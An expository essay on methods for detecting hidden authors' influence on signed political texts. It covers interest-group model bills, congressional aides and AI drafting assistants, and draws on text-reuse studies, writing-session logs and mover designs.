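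Interest groups can be a more important source of a state law's wording than other states are. In *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, Jansa and Garrett (2015) studied two kinds of law: restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion, promoted by Americans United for Life, and "Stand Your Ground" self-defense laws, promoted by ALEC. They computed the cosine similarity between each state's law, earlier states' laws and the group's model, then built a network for each kind of law by linking each state to the text its law most resembled. The interest group was the most central source in both networks. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law had a similarity of 0.948 to ALEC's model. The state copied whole passages word for word but extended the protection to business owners.

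To count bills derived from ALEC proposals, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained a program to classify bills by the two- and three-word sequences and the topics they shared with each proposal. The bills it identified made up about 0.8 percent of all introduced bills and 0.7 percent of all enacted ones. Hertel-Fernandez's dissertation shows that nearly half of the ALEC-derived bills concerned health care or education. ALEC's share of introduced bills rose from about 0.5 percent in 1995 to a peak of 1.3 percent in 2010.

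*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared 1,804 state and federal bills that regulate AI with three model bills. One model reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from ALEC. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a model. Two sentences matched closely if they scored at least 80 percent on a similarity measure based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other.

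Twelve bills met this standard for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025, and Pham and colleagues suggest that critical press coverage may have contributed. Connecticut's SB 2, which journalists had linked to Workday's model, fell below the cutoff, while an Oklahoma bill they had not mentioned met it. There are few enough matches that people could read them all, which is a better check than any cutoff.

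### Does shared wording mean shared policy?

Linder and colleagues tested whether text reuse tracks policy, using about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Pairs from the same table scored higher than pairs from different tables, as they should if reuse tracks policy, but not by enough to make the method a good general detector. On a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, alignment reached 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06.

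Pairs of bills with alignment scores above 100 very often came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored far lower. This is partly because the test was hard, since two bills can share a table and a subject but propose different things. Legislatures can also word the same proposal in many ways, and alignment detects only the versions that share text.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the bills' sponsors. The score was almost unrelated to the sponsors' ideological closeness for a typical pair of bills, but strongly related to it among the highest-scoring pairs. Expected scores were also about 46 percent higher between states with a history of adopting each other's policies. So a low score is very weak evidence that two texts differ in substance, but a high score is good evidence that they are similar, except in the occasional case where one text drops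 a "not."

An assistant's sentence in a senator's letter is some evidence that the assistant influenced the letter, but a researcher learns little from not finding one, because the senator may have kept the assistant's argument and changed the words.

### Why matching text may not show influence

Even a real match can mislead about where a text came from. Two bills may define a term the same way because both follow an existing statute. For example, the Small Business Empowerment Act was one of the earliest bills to match the Affordable Care Act, but the section it matched defines a small employer, and that definition could easily come from an older law.

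Whole bills can also share a common source. Florida passed its self-defense law early in 2005, and ALEC then promoted a similar model. If a later state's law resembles both, its drafters may have copied ALEC's model, Florida's law, or the law of a third state that had copied either one. The highest similarity score identifies the closest text, which may not be the one the drafters used.

Dates do not always show which text was copied from the other. The Lawyers' Committee released its model AI bill in December 2023, yet Pham and colleagues found four bills from 2023 that closely match it. The committee may have taken wording from those bills or from a source they shared. The study compared only the latest version of each bill, so legislators may also have added the matching wording after the model bill came out. Wilkerson and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked beyond the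 Affordable Care Act. Most laws circulate as drafts for months or years before they pass, and during that time wording can move between them and other bills in either direction.

Unknown sources make this worse. If a lobbyist privately gives the same draft to legislators in two states, a search will find the two bills but not the lobbyist, and it will look as if one state copied the other. DSSG also warns that people can rewrite a bill to avoid detection, though doing so every time is at least a nuisance.

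Even when the source of copied wording is certain, the copying does not by itself show whether the source changed the user's views. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon state representative, introduced ALEC's model bills on budget reform under his own name, and several of the provisions became law. Hertel-Fernandez recounts that Whisnant's staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week during the session. Whisnant had chosen to join ALEC and paid $50 a year in dues. He used ALEC's text, but as a conservative who joined a conservative organization, he may have wanted budget reform anyway.

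Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his method cannot show whether using ALEC's language changed the substance of legislators' bills. He assumes that legislators who used it would otherwise have written different legislation, and he calls this "an untestable assumption" because nobody can observe a world without ALEC. His earlier finding that sympathetic legislators are the most likely to use business groups' bills is a reason to doubt the assumption, at least about a bill's general direction.

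A model bill can still influence the details of what a legislator endorses. ALEC wrote several bills to make it harder for unions to collect money from their members. One kind required workers to sign a form before a union could deduct money for political spending from their pay, another prevented payroll deductions from going to politics, and a third would have ended workers' contributions to unions altogether. A legislator who wanted to weaken unions might have accepted any of these. If she picked one because it was ready to file, the model bill determined how far she went, though not which side she took. Copying can therefore be strong evidence that a text influenced the strength of a commitment but only weak evidence that it influenced the direction.

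Someone who asks a drafting assistant for a letter supporting a bail bill already supports the bill, but the letter's reasons and the firmness of its wording may well come from the assistant.

### When the source is a language model

Copied wording is easier to trace from a drafting assistant than from a lobbyist. Researchers who run the assistant can save every suggestion and the time it appeared, so they have the complete source text and know that it came before the words the person typed next. They can skip much of the work involved in studying model bills, such as guessing at private drafts and working out who copied whom. They still have to align each suggestion with the endorsed text to see how much of it was kept.

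The methods need adjusting because letters and posts are much shorter than bills. A five-word suggestion can score at most 10 points, so a person could accept every word of it without coming near DSSG's cutoff of 100. It is better to divide the score by the suggestion's maximum possible score. Letters also have boilerplate, such as "I am writing to urge you" and "thank you for your time." Linder's adjustment would work here too, with letters people wrote unaided as the comparison texts.

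People will also write some of the suggested words without having seen them. To estimate how often, researchers can have the assistant generate suggestions for a control group at the same points as for other users, but save them without showing them. Suppose that 12 percent of the control group's words match these hidden suggestions, and 30 percent of the assisted group's words match the suggestions they saw. Seeing the suggestions then accounts for about 18 percentage points of the matching words. For wording, this addresses the problem that Hertel-Fernandez could handle only by assumption. Because the experiment compares groups, it does not show which sentences a particular writer would have written anyway.

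Alignment is also useful when a person writes a draft and the assistant revises it. The two versions should score as highly similar, so the mismatches are of more interest than the score. The alignment lists each word that the assistant added, dropped or replaced. An inserted "not" lowers the score by only a point or so, but it appears in the list as a gap that the writer can check. Software that showed legislators these gaps before they signed would catch some errors that a single similarity score would hide.

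All this depends on having the log. Outside an experiment, researchers usually have only the endorsed text, so they have no source to compare it with. Everyone who copies ALEC's model bill starts from the same document, but a language model generates each word according to probabilities, so the same request can produce different text a minute later. Suppose that a second draft has a 90 percent chance of repeating each word of the first, as long as it has repeated all the words before. It would then match the first ten words about 35 percent of the time, and the first 50 words about 0.5 percent of the time. Real models do not behave this regularly, but long exact matches become rare for the same reason.

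A researcher could try to recreate the source by asking the model for many drafts and comparing each with the endorsed text. She would need the original request, which signers seldom publish, and any notes or earlier drafts included with it. She would also need the same version of the model, and companies replace their models often. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one will resemble the text by chance, so she would have to generate just as many for comparable texts known to have been written without AI help. Without such a reconstruction, outsiders depend on accidents like the "Claude responded:" left in the summary from Anna Paulina Luna's office. Detectors of AI-written text don't need a source document, but they only estimate whether a machine wrote the words and don't identify the suggestion the words came from.

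Language models can also produce misleading matches. If two legislators in different states ask the same chatbot for the same kind of bill, they may receive similar passages, and a text reuse search would make it look as if one had copied the other. A model trained on existing statutes and published model bills might also reproduce some of ALEC's phrasing for a legislator who has never dealt with ALEC. A researcher who found the match might infer lobbying. ALEC would in a sense have influenced the bill, but neither ALEC nor the legislator would know it.

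The method can't detect reworded suggestions, even when the log is complete. A writer might see the suggestion "a person may use deadly force if he reasonably believes," like the idea, and type "anyone may respond with lethal force when they believe it is needed." The alignment score would be 2, the same as for a writer who ignores the suggestion and types "force is never the answer."

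## Tracing ideas after the wording has changed

Researchers can still trace an idea after a writer has reworded it by comparing texts by content instead of wording. Asking writers where an idea came from is unreliable. In the experiment behind *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people remembered the source of an idea less well than the source of a written-out text, and when they had forgotten, they tended to credit themselves with the idea. They did worst when the AI had helped only with finding the ideas or only with writing them up. Many people use drafting assistants this way, so researchers need a record made during the writing.

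### Recording and labeling a session

The log should contain every keystroke, each suggestion and its time, and what the writer did about it. One early public collection, *CoAuthor* (2022), holds 1,445 sessions by 63 writers. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which reanalyzed the collection, reports 13 types of logged event, each with its time and source. CoAuthor's software marked suggestions as dismissed if the writer kept typing, clicked elsewhere or pressed the escape key. That label covers both writers who never read the suggestions and writers who read one, liked the idea and typed their own version.

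To tell these two people apart, researchers have to compare what the suggestion was about with what the person typed next. Here is an invented log from a letter about a bail bill:

| Time | Event | Text | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:05 | Writer types | "Jail before trial is expensive." | Costs |
| 0:14 | Suggestion appears | "Innocent people can lose their jobs while they wait." | Jobs |
| 0:19 | Writer types | "My neighbor lost his job after four days in a cell." | Jobs |

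The writer accepted none of the suggested text, and her second sentence shares no words with it. Word alignment would find no link, but the topic labels show that she turned from costs to jobs just after seeing the suggestion about jobs.

Bhat and colleagues did this on a large scale, using logs from the 2023 experiment on social media posts. After dropping incomplete recordings and those with unusual writing or pause times, they had 1,291 of the original 1,506 sessions, one per writer: 462 without AI, 423 with an assistant that favored social media and 406 with one that criticized it. They split each assisted session into bursts, the text written between two pauses, and matched each burst with the suggestions that appeared after it. They split the unassisted essays into sentences.

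To build a list of topics, they then had a language model read 30 percent of the text and propose up to three topics for each sentence. A clustering program sorted the several thousand proposed topics into 40 groups, which two researchers merged and divided until they had 20. For example, they combined anxiety and depression into "mental health." Because a single sentence can mention both loneliness and cyberbullying, a second model split each burst into pieces and gave each piece one of the 20 labels.

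The team discarded pieces with no specific topic, such as "social media is good for society." They checked 166 of the discarded pieces by hand and estimated that topics missing from their list made up only 4.7 percent of the data. Dropping general verdicts makes sense for tracing ideas, but the analysis can then detect only a topic shift, not an expressed shift. Some topics also suit either side. Both assistants often brought up friends and family, one to praise social media and the other to criticize it. To follow positions as well, a researcher has to label each piece for both its topic and the side it takes.

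The last steps are to separate the words each person accepted from the words they typed, and to relate both to the topics of the suggestions they saw.

### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues studied how writers get from a suggestion to their next sentence. They had 19 people in the US and UK write about social media with a slanted assistant. Immediately afterwards, they interviewed each person for 30 to 45 minutes while replaying the session, pausing at suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. They describe a three-stage process they call reactive writing, because people respond to ideas on the screen instead of starting with their own.

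The researchers call the first stage attention capture. The assistant offered a suggestion after the writer had paused for about two seconds, which is often when a writer is working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another found it easier to read a sentence and decide whether she agreed than to compose one.

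In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, mostly based on whether she agrees with it. Many suggestions pass this test because people agree with many things they would never have thought to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong." The essay covered fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which the participant had planned to discuss. Two others came to trust the assistant enough to accept sentences before they had finished reading them.

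The third stage is post-hoc personalization, in which writers make the idea their own. One man accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt he should explain why he had said it, and described his own experience. He wrote about it to support a sentence the assistant had supplied, though a reader would probably take the story as the most authentic part of his essay.

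Rejected suggestions can start the same process. A participant who disliked social media kept getting suggestions in its favor and said they were "making me want to argue against this." Another saw a suggestion he disagreed with and wrote negatively about the same topic. In these cases the assistant moved the essay toward the topic of its suggestions and may have pushed the essay's position away from theirs. Researchers who scored only the position might conclude that the assistant had backfired or had no effect, and miss its effect on the topic.

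The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often they happen. Only nineteen people were interviewed, and three of them mostly found the assistant a nuisance. The interviewers also asked people whether particular sentences had come from a suggestion, which may have led some to see more influence than there was.

### Topics suggested and topics written

The logs are better for estimating how common this is. Bhat and colleagues compared each topic's share of an assistant's suggestions with its share of the finished essays written with that assistant. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the essays' text.

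Twenty topics and two assistants give 40 such pairs. The best-fit line through them has a slope of 0.64, so a topic with 10 percentage points more of the suggestions had about 6.4 points more of the text. Its R² is 0.85, so it accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the topics' shares of the text. For the text that people typed themselves, the slope falls to 0.24 and R² to 0.51.

Each pair of figures is an average over some 400 writers. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, which makes it look as if suggestions almost determined what people wrote about. The researchers therefore also compared topics person by person. Each suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the final essay, and with 1.95 more words that the person had typed.

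They also found that the odds of a topic appearing anywhere in the essay were 3.97 times as high for people who had seen at least one suggestion on it, and the odds of it appearing in their self-written text were 1.65 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 percent of people would write about a topic without seeing a suggestion, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 0.99, or 50 percent of people, and multiplying by 1.65 gives 0.41, or 29 percent.

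On average, people accepted about 31 percent of their text from the assistant, but that figure excludes sentences they wrote themselves in response to suggestions. If we take the two word estimates at face value, the writer typed 1.95 of every 4.43 extra words on a suggested topic, or 44 percent. Counting accepted words can also overstate influence, because people sometimes accept a sentence they were about to write anyway. One participant said the assistant's text was "along the lines of what I was thinking."

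Writing times also suggest that people did more with suggestions than accept or ignore them. If accepting 31 percent of an essay saved a matching amount of work, people with an assistant should have finished about 31 percent sooner. They finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, taking 248 to 250 seconds on average, compared with 269 without AI.

Some of the missing time went into reading. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session, during which people were not typing, because a suggestion disappeared when they resumed. People also pause without an assistant, so the researchers calculated how long suggestions would have been on screen for the unassisted writers, and got 72 seconds. The difference suggests that people spent at least 37 seconds, about 15 percent of the session, considering the suggestions.

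### Which way the influence runs

An assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. If a woman begins a paragraph about loneliness, the assistant will probably suggest something about loneliness, and she may then write three more sentences on the subject that she already planned to write. The log would show a suggestion followed by her own words on the same topic, just as it would if the suggestion had given her the idea, even though her writing had prompted the suggestion.

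This problem affects all the person-by-person results (the 4.43 and 1.95 words and both odds ratios). They compare topics on which a person saw suggestions with topics on which she did not, and her own text helped determine which topics drew suggestions. The word counts have a further weakness, because a person who spends longer on her essay will usually write more words and see more suggestions, even if the suggestions have no effect. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal," and the formulas they give do not adjust for session length or for what the person had already written.

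Any one writer's plans have less effect on the 40 averages, but popular topics can still produce a correlation. Many people mention friends and family when they write about social media, and a model trained on people's writing will tend to suggest the same topics. These topics would rank high in both the suggestions and the essays even if nobody read the suggestions.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both difficulties, because the three groups would have written about much the same topics if everyone had worked alone. Suppose loneliness takes up 9 percent of the text in the group without AI, 15 percent with the critical assistant and 5 percent with the favorable one. The critical assistant then added about 6 percentage points and the favorable one removed about 4. Some of the loneliness suggestions were replies to people who had already raised the subject, but this doesn't bias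 the comparison, because about as many people in the other groups would have raised it.

Bhat and colleagues also report this comparison and find the same pattern. People with the favorable assistant devoted more of their text to global connections and to friends and family than people without AI did. Those with the critical assistant devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. The unassisted essays also covered a wider range of topics than either assisted group's. This is the best evidence in the study that the assistants changed what people wrote about. The evidence for time savings relies on the same random assignment.

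The researchers removed about 14 percent of the sessions after random assignment, partly because of unusual pauses. An assistant changes how people pause, so the filter may have removed different kinds of people from different groups. Repeating the comparison with every usable session would show whether this affected the result.

Random assignment also doesn't make every comparison between people in different groups fair. To study rejected suggestions, a researcher might compare the assisted writers who accepted nothing with the whole unassisted group. Any difference could come from the writers themselves, because those who accepted nothing may have had firmer opinions or more to say from the start, while the unassisted group includes all kinds of writers. Comparing the self-written text of everyone in each group is safer.

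Hidden suggestions can correct a count of matching words, and they could also make comparisons within a session valid. At each pause, the software would decide at random whether to show a suggestion or only save it, instead of hiding every suggestion from a control group. Researchers would then compare how often people write about the suggestion's topic in their next burst of writing when they see it and when they don't. The comparison remains valid even if suggestions depend heavily on the earlier text, because shown and hidden suggestions depend on it in the same way. This design would probably underestimate the effect, since an idea shown early in the session can resurface after a later suggestion that the software hid.

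### Working without a log

Most signed text comes with no log of how it was written. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) observes that many of the tools that track AI contributions work only inside their own editors, so they record nothing written elsewhere. In August 2026, an AI-text detector labeled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said that nobody could doubt the piece gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs.

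Researchers can still study a large group of users by finding out what the assistant tends to argue. They give it the same request many times, extract the arguments from each draft, and count how often each argument appears. They then count the same arguments in the texts of people who used the assistant and of people who wrote unaided. If the assistant supplies arguments, its users will make its favorites more often than unaided writers do. The percentages below are invented, for letters supporting a bail bill:

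| Argument | AI drafts | Unaided letters | Assistant users' letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in jail lose their jobs | 85% | 80% | 82% |
| Other states cut detention without more crime | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| A story about someone the writer knows | 0% | 30% | 18% |

Suppose that a share w of the users take their arguments from a draft and the rest write what they would have written alone. Then, for each argument:

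users' rate = (1 − w) × unaided rate + w × draft rate

w = (users' rate − unaided rate) / (draft rate − unaided rate)

For the argument about other states, w is 20 / 50, or 0.4, and it is also 0.4 in the other two rows, so the letters look as if 40 percent of users had taken their arguments from the assistant. Real users mix the assistant's ideas with their own, so w only summarizes how far the group has moved toward the drafts.

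Some rows are more informative than others. With 200 letters in each group, chance typically changes the difference between two of these rates by about 4 points. Chance could therefore easily explain the 2-point difference for lost jobs, but it is very unlikely to explain the 20-point difference for other states. When nearly everyone makes an argument unaided, we learn almost nothing about the assistant from finding that argument in a user's letter.

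The third row shows the need to look for what has gone missing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared kinds of argument in this way and found that human-written essays drew more on personal experience, while model-written essays relied more on statistics and logic. Essays by heavy users of a language model cited experts and statistics more often than essays by people who wrote without one. Heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone who had access to a model with everyone who did not.

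The number of drafts needed depends on how much the model repeats itself. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, asked GPT-4 to continue a Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In 50 of 100 continuations, the policeman told him to take the second left. None resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. To count such repetitions, the researchers had a model judge whether each continuation contained a similar plot element, whatever the wording. On 20 test pairs, its answers closely matched the average judgment of four people.

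Twenty drafts are enough to find an idea that the model includes half the time, but they have a 36 percent chance of missing one that it includes 5 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). With 100 drafts, that chance falls below 1 percent.

Models repeat arguments as well as plots. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with human contributors' essays from 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. A modest number of drafts should therefore capture most of what an assistant will say by default. However, 77 percent of the models' main arguments also appeared in at least one human contributor's essay, so finding one of these arguments in a user's letter would usually be weak evidence that it came from the assistant.

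Supporting reasons make better markers. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with only 9.1 percent of the models'. Almost half of the models' reasons belonged to groups of similar reasons that came mostly from models. A researcher should look for reasons that the assistant gives often and people rarely give. Kim and colleagues also gave the five models a particular contributor's main argument, background and tone, and the models supported that argument with nearly the same reasons as one another. This suggests that researchers should generate drafts that take the same position as each user. Otherwise, the comparison won't separate the reasons an assistant supplies from the position the user already held.

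In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines for reviews of scientific papers. They compared each review with three AI reviews that gave the same paper the same score, which holds the position fixed. A program extracted the reviewer's judgments, suggestions and questions, leaving out plain descriptions of the paper. It then converted each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used cosine similarity to find the closest claim in the AI reviews.

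The typical similarity was about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and 0.64 for human ones. Human reviews that an AI had polished also stayed near 0.64, so the similarity depended on the ideas rather than the style. The full system, which also used features of the wording, caught 91 percent of AI reviews made with models and instructions it had trained on, but only 65 percent when both were new. Researchers studying letters to Congress would face the same difficulty, since they seldom see the request made to the AI.

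The user's request can also supply ideas. If a user tells the assistant to mention that other states have cut detention, the argument will appear in every draft, but it is the user's own. Rajendhran and colleagues measured this effect with IdeaLens, a detector that takes an outline of a text and estimates whether its ideas came from a person or an AI. They had a model write documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in 94.9 percent of cases when the plan gave only a topic, but in 6.8 percent when it gave a full outline. A many-drafts study that starts from a guessed, one-line request will therefore credit the assistant with ideas that some users put into their own requests.

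The choice of comparison texts can also introduce errors. Letters written before chatbots existed are free of AI influence, but people may have learned new arguments from the news since then. Recent letters written without AI help avoid that problem, but their writers may have picked up the reasons the assistant gives most often from AI-written articles, which would hide some of its influence. People who choose to use an assistant may also differ from those who don't, a problem researchers can solve only by randomly assigning some people to write alone.

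A suggestion's influence is even harder to detect from outside when the user argues against it. Suppose a supporter of the bail bill sees a warning that released defendants will miss court, rejects it, and writes a paragraph explaining why text message reminders work. That paragraph might match nothing in drafts that support the bill. Matching by topic would flag it, but would also flag everyone who thought of missed court dates without help.

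All these methods describe groups, but people often want to judge a single text. IdeaLens classifies individual texts, and it can recognize AI ideas in human wording. Rajendhran and colleagues asked people to write 50 stories from outlines of AI-written ones. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in 68 percent of them, while a leading detector of AI wording flagged 8 percent. But this was a small test on fiction, and IdeaLens is less accurate on texts under 500 words, which would include many letters. It also labels the ideas in a text either "human" or "AI", even when they came from both.

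IdeaLens estimated a 98.3 percent probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's article came from AI. The researchers stress that this is a prediction, not evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the prediction is right, he may have already believed everything in the article before he used the chatbot.

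## Separating the hidden writer's influence from the signer's

Without a source text or a log, researchers can still compare signed text from before and after a change of hidden writer. If a senator's speeches take up a new subject just after a speechwriter joins her office, and the speechwriter's previous employer drops that subject, the speechwriter probably contributed to both changes. Political scientists have studied job changes among congressional aides this way, and researchers can adapt the method to drafting assistants.

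The main difficulty is selection, because people tend to end up with hidden writers who suit them. Conservative legislators hire conservative aides, so their speeches would match their aides' views even if the aides only took dictation. People also choose which assistant to use and which jobs to give it. If a press secretary writes attacks on the other party herself and leaves birthday greetings to a chatbot, the chatbot's texts will be milder than hers even though it moderated nothing.

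### Members who exchanged staff

To get beyond a simple match between aides and employers, Montgomery and Nyhan, in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied House members who had employed the same aide. They used employment records for the Congresses of 1997 to 2010, and linked two members if an aide had worked for both during the current Congress or the two before it. If aides have influence, linked members should be more alike than their parties and districts would predict. The model was:

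member's score = ρ × average score of linked members + effects of party, district and other traits + error

Here ρ (rho) is how much a member's predicted score changes when the average for her linked colleagues changes by one point. Montgomery and Nyhan estimated ρ for voting records and for a measure of how many bills a member introduces and how far those bills get. They first used senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, then added policy aides, such as legislative assistants. The table gives each estimate of ρ with its 95 percent interval.

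| Outcome | Senior aides only | Senior and policy aides |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness in moving bills | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) |
| Voting record | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Members whose offices exchanged senior aides tended to be similarly effective, but they voted more alike only when the exchanges included policy aides. This fits the aides' jobs, since chiefs of staff negotiate with other offices while policy aides follow the hundreds of votes that come to the floor. The effects are small, though. If the colleagues linked to a member by these exchanges vote one point further to the right, her predicted position moves by only about 0.03 points.

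These figures measure influence only if linked members would otherwise have been no more alike than other members with the same party, kind of district and other measured traits. That is doubtful, because an aide who leaves one hard-line Republican will probably look for a job with another. Montgomery and Nyhan therefore repeated the analysis with aides too junior to affect votes. If like-minded hiring explained the result, members who had exchanged junior aides should also vote alike. The estimate was only 0.006, but its interval, from −0.016 to 0.067, includes the original 0.028. Like-minded hiring could therefore explain the whole voting result, and Montgomery and Nyhan believe it explains part of it.

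Some state legislatures make several legislators share an aide, which allows a different test. Landgrave (2021), in *Essays on State Legislative Staffers*, compared how pairs of legislators voted on each bill in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico. After controlling for party, pairs who shared an aide agreed about as often as other pairs in Arizona and Indiana, and 4.6 percentage points less often in New Mexico.

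Selection should have made legislators who shared an aide agree more often. In Arizona, for example, legislators from the same district were 13 points more likely to share one. The lack of extra agreement is therefore evidence against much influence from aides. But Landgrave also found that pairs in Arizona and New Mexico who would share an aide in the next session already agreed less often. Their future aide could not have caused that, so the pairs must have differed in some way the data did not capture.

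Landgrave's result is compatible with the findings from Congress, because these state aides have far less opportunity to influence anyone. Each of the three houses had half an aide or fewer per legislator, while the US House had 20. Staff turnover was 76 percent in New Mexico and 20 percent in the US House. Some aides worked for one legislator in the morning and another in the afternoon, and were expected under professional guidance to keep each legislator's business confidential.

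### The mover design

A mover design estimates a hidden contributor's influence from what changes when that contributor moves from one office to another. Economists have long used the method to separate a worker's effect on wages from the employer's. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, adapted it to congressional offices, where a team of aides writes the bills and nobody outside can see who wrote which. Their equation is:

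y<sub>jt</sub> = γ<sub>j</sub> + Σα<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>jt</sub>

Here y<sub>jt</sub> is the number of bills introduced in quarter t that representative j backed from the first day. γ<sub>j</sub> is the representative's own effect, and α<sub>i</sub> is the effect of aide i, added up over everyone working in the office that quarter. τ<sub>t</sub> covers whatever raises or lowers output in all offices at once, such as an election, and ε<sub>jt</sub> is the error.

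Kao and Ji used House payroll records for 2016 to 2022 to study 732 representatives and roughly 15,000 aides, about 2,800 of whom changed offices. The estimates depend on these movers, because if aides never changed offices, no one could tell from the records whether an office was productive because of its representative or its staff.

Suppose that an aide named Nora leaves Representative Abbott for Representative Boone at the end of the spring, and nobody else moves. The offices produce these numbers of bills:

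| Quarter | Abbott's office | Boone's office |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, Nora works for Abbott | 20 | 10 |
| Summer, Nora works for Boone | 12 | 14 |

Abbott's output falls by 8 and Boone's rises by 4. If Nora contributes α bills wherever she works, and the change of season adds τ to both offices, then:

−α + τ = −8

α + τ = 4

Adding the two equations gives τ = −2, so α = 6. Without Nora, Abbott's office would have produced 14 bills in the spring. She therefore accounts for 6 of the 10 bills in the spring gap between the offices, or 60 percent. The other 4 come from what stays in each office, including the representative and the rest of the staff. With real data, the researchers fit thousands of such equations at once.

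This design allows for one kind of selection, in which productive representatives hire productive aides, because the equation includes a separate effect for each representative and each aide. It fails if something else about an office changes when an aide moves. If Boone became a committee chair that summer and hired Nora to handle the extra bills, her estimated effect would wrongly include those bills.

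Kao and Ji looked for signs of this and found that output showed no trend in the quarters before an aide moved, changed in the quarter of the move and then stayed at its new level. This makes a gradual cause unlikely, but a sudden one, like Boone's promotion, would produce the same pattern. A sudden cause is less of a worry because former aides gave their own promotion as the main reason for moving. An office can have only 18 full-time aides, so someone who wants a better title often has to go elsewhere, whatever the new office's plans.

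Kao and Ji concluded that aides account for at least 40 percent of the gap in bill output between above-median and below-median offices. Their main methods gave figures between 37 and 49 percent, and adding aides who never changed offices raised the share to roughly 65 percent. The aides' share was smaller, 20 to 25 percent, for whether bills left committee or passed the House.

These percentages include the influence of anyone or anything that stays with an aide when she changes offices. If a lobbyist follows Nora from office to office with ready-made bills, the lobbyist's work counts as Nora's. The same is true of a chatbot she used in both jobs.

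Kao and Ji also found that an aide's effect on an office disappeared in the quarter the aide left. This counts against the assumption behind Montgomery and Nyhan's method that aides have a lasting effect on their former employers. An aide's advice might still outlast her output, since a member can keep voting as a former aide recommended.

### Whose politics the bills express

Kao and Ji also estimated the politics of each office's bills, since a count of bills does not measure their substance. They used DW-NOMINATE, a method that places legislators and votes on a scale according to who votes with whom. Its first dimension runs from left to right. The second captures divisions that cut across the parties, and scholars have found it hard to interpret.

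For each bill that reached a recorded vote, DW-NOMINATE estimates the point on the scale that divides supporters from opponents. Kao and Ji averaged these points for each office and treated each average as a blend of the representative's and the aides' positions, weighted by how many bills each contributed. If a representative at 0.8 contributes 12 bills and her aides at 0.4 contribute 4, the office's position is (12 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4) / 16, or 0.7.

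On the left-right dimension, representatives accounted for about 70 percent of the differences between offices. Within each party, the aides' share was −22 percent, meaning aides pulled the more extreme offices back toward the rest of the party. For example, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, writes bills that rank in the 98th percentile for liberalism, but her aides rank only in the 58th percentile among Democratic staff. On the second dimension, aides accounted for about 80 percent of the differences.

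The firmest of these findings is that representatives drive most left-right differences. The point that divides a bill's supporters from its opponents depends on both the bill's own position and the existing law it would replace. When Kao and Ji estimated the bills' own positions instead, the aides' share of left-right differences fell to 1.5 percent across all offices. Within parties it was −3.8 percent, with an interval that included zero, so the evidence that aides moderate extreme members is weak.

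The weights are also open to question because they are based on the assumption that an aide who produces more bills has more say over what the bills propose. A prolific drafter may just be good at following instructions.

Kao and Ji suggest that voters constrain representatives on partisan questions but have little control over aides. A district's vote for Donald Trump predicted its representative's politics much better than those of the representative's aides. If they are right, hidden writers have the most freedom on questions that voters and parties are not watching. Researchers studying drafting assistants should therefore examine technical provisions as well as partisan positions.

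### When the hidden writer is an assistant

An assistant can take the aide's place in the equation:

score of office j's texts in month t = office j's usual score + effect of month t + β × (1 if the office uses the assistant that month, 0 if not) + error

Here β is the average steering if the office would otherwise have written without AI. To estimate it, researchers need some offices to start using an assistant, stop using one or switch to another while other offices carry on as before. If every office adopted the same assistant in the same month, the estimated effect of that month would include the assistant's whole effect. This is a serious limitation for assistants that millions of people share.

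Following an aide who drafts with a chatbot as she moves to a new office would not isolate the chatbot's influence either, because she brings her own opinions with her. Researchers need changes in chatbot access that are unrelated to what people want to say. Four kinds of event might provide them.

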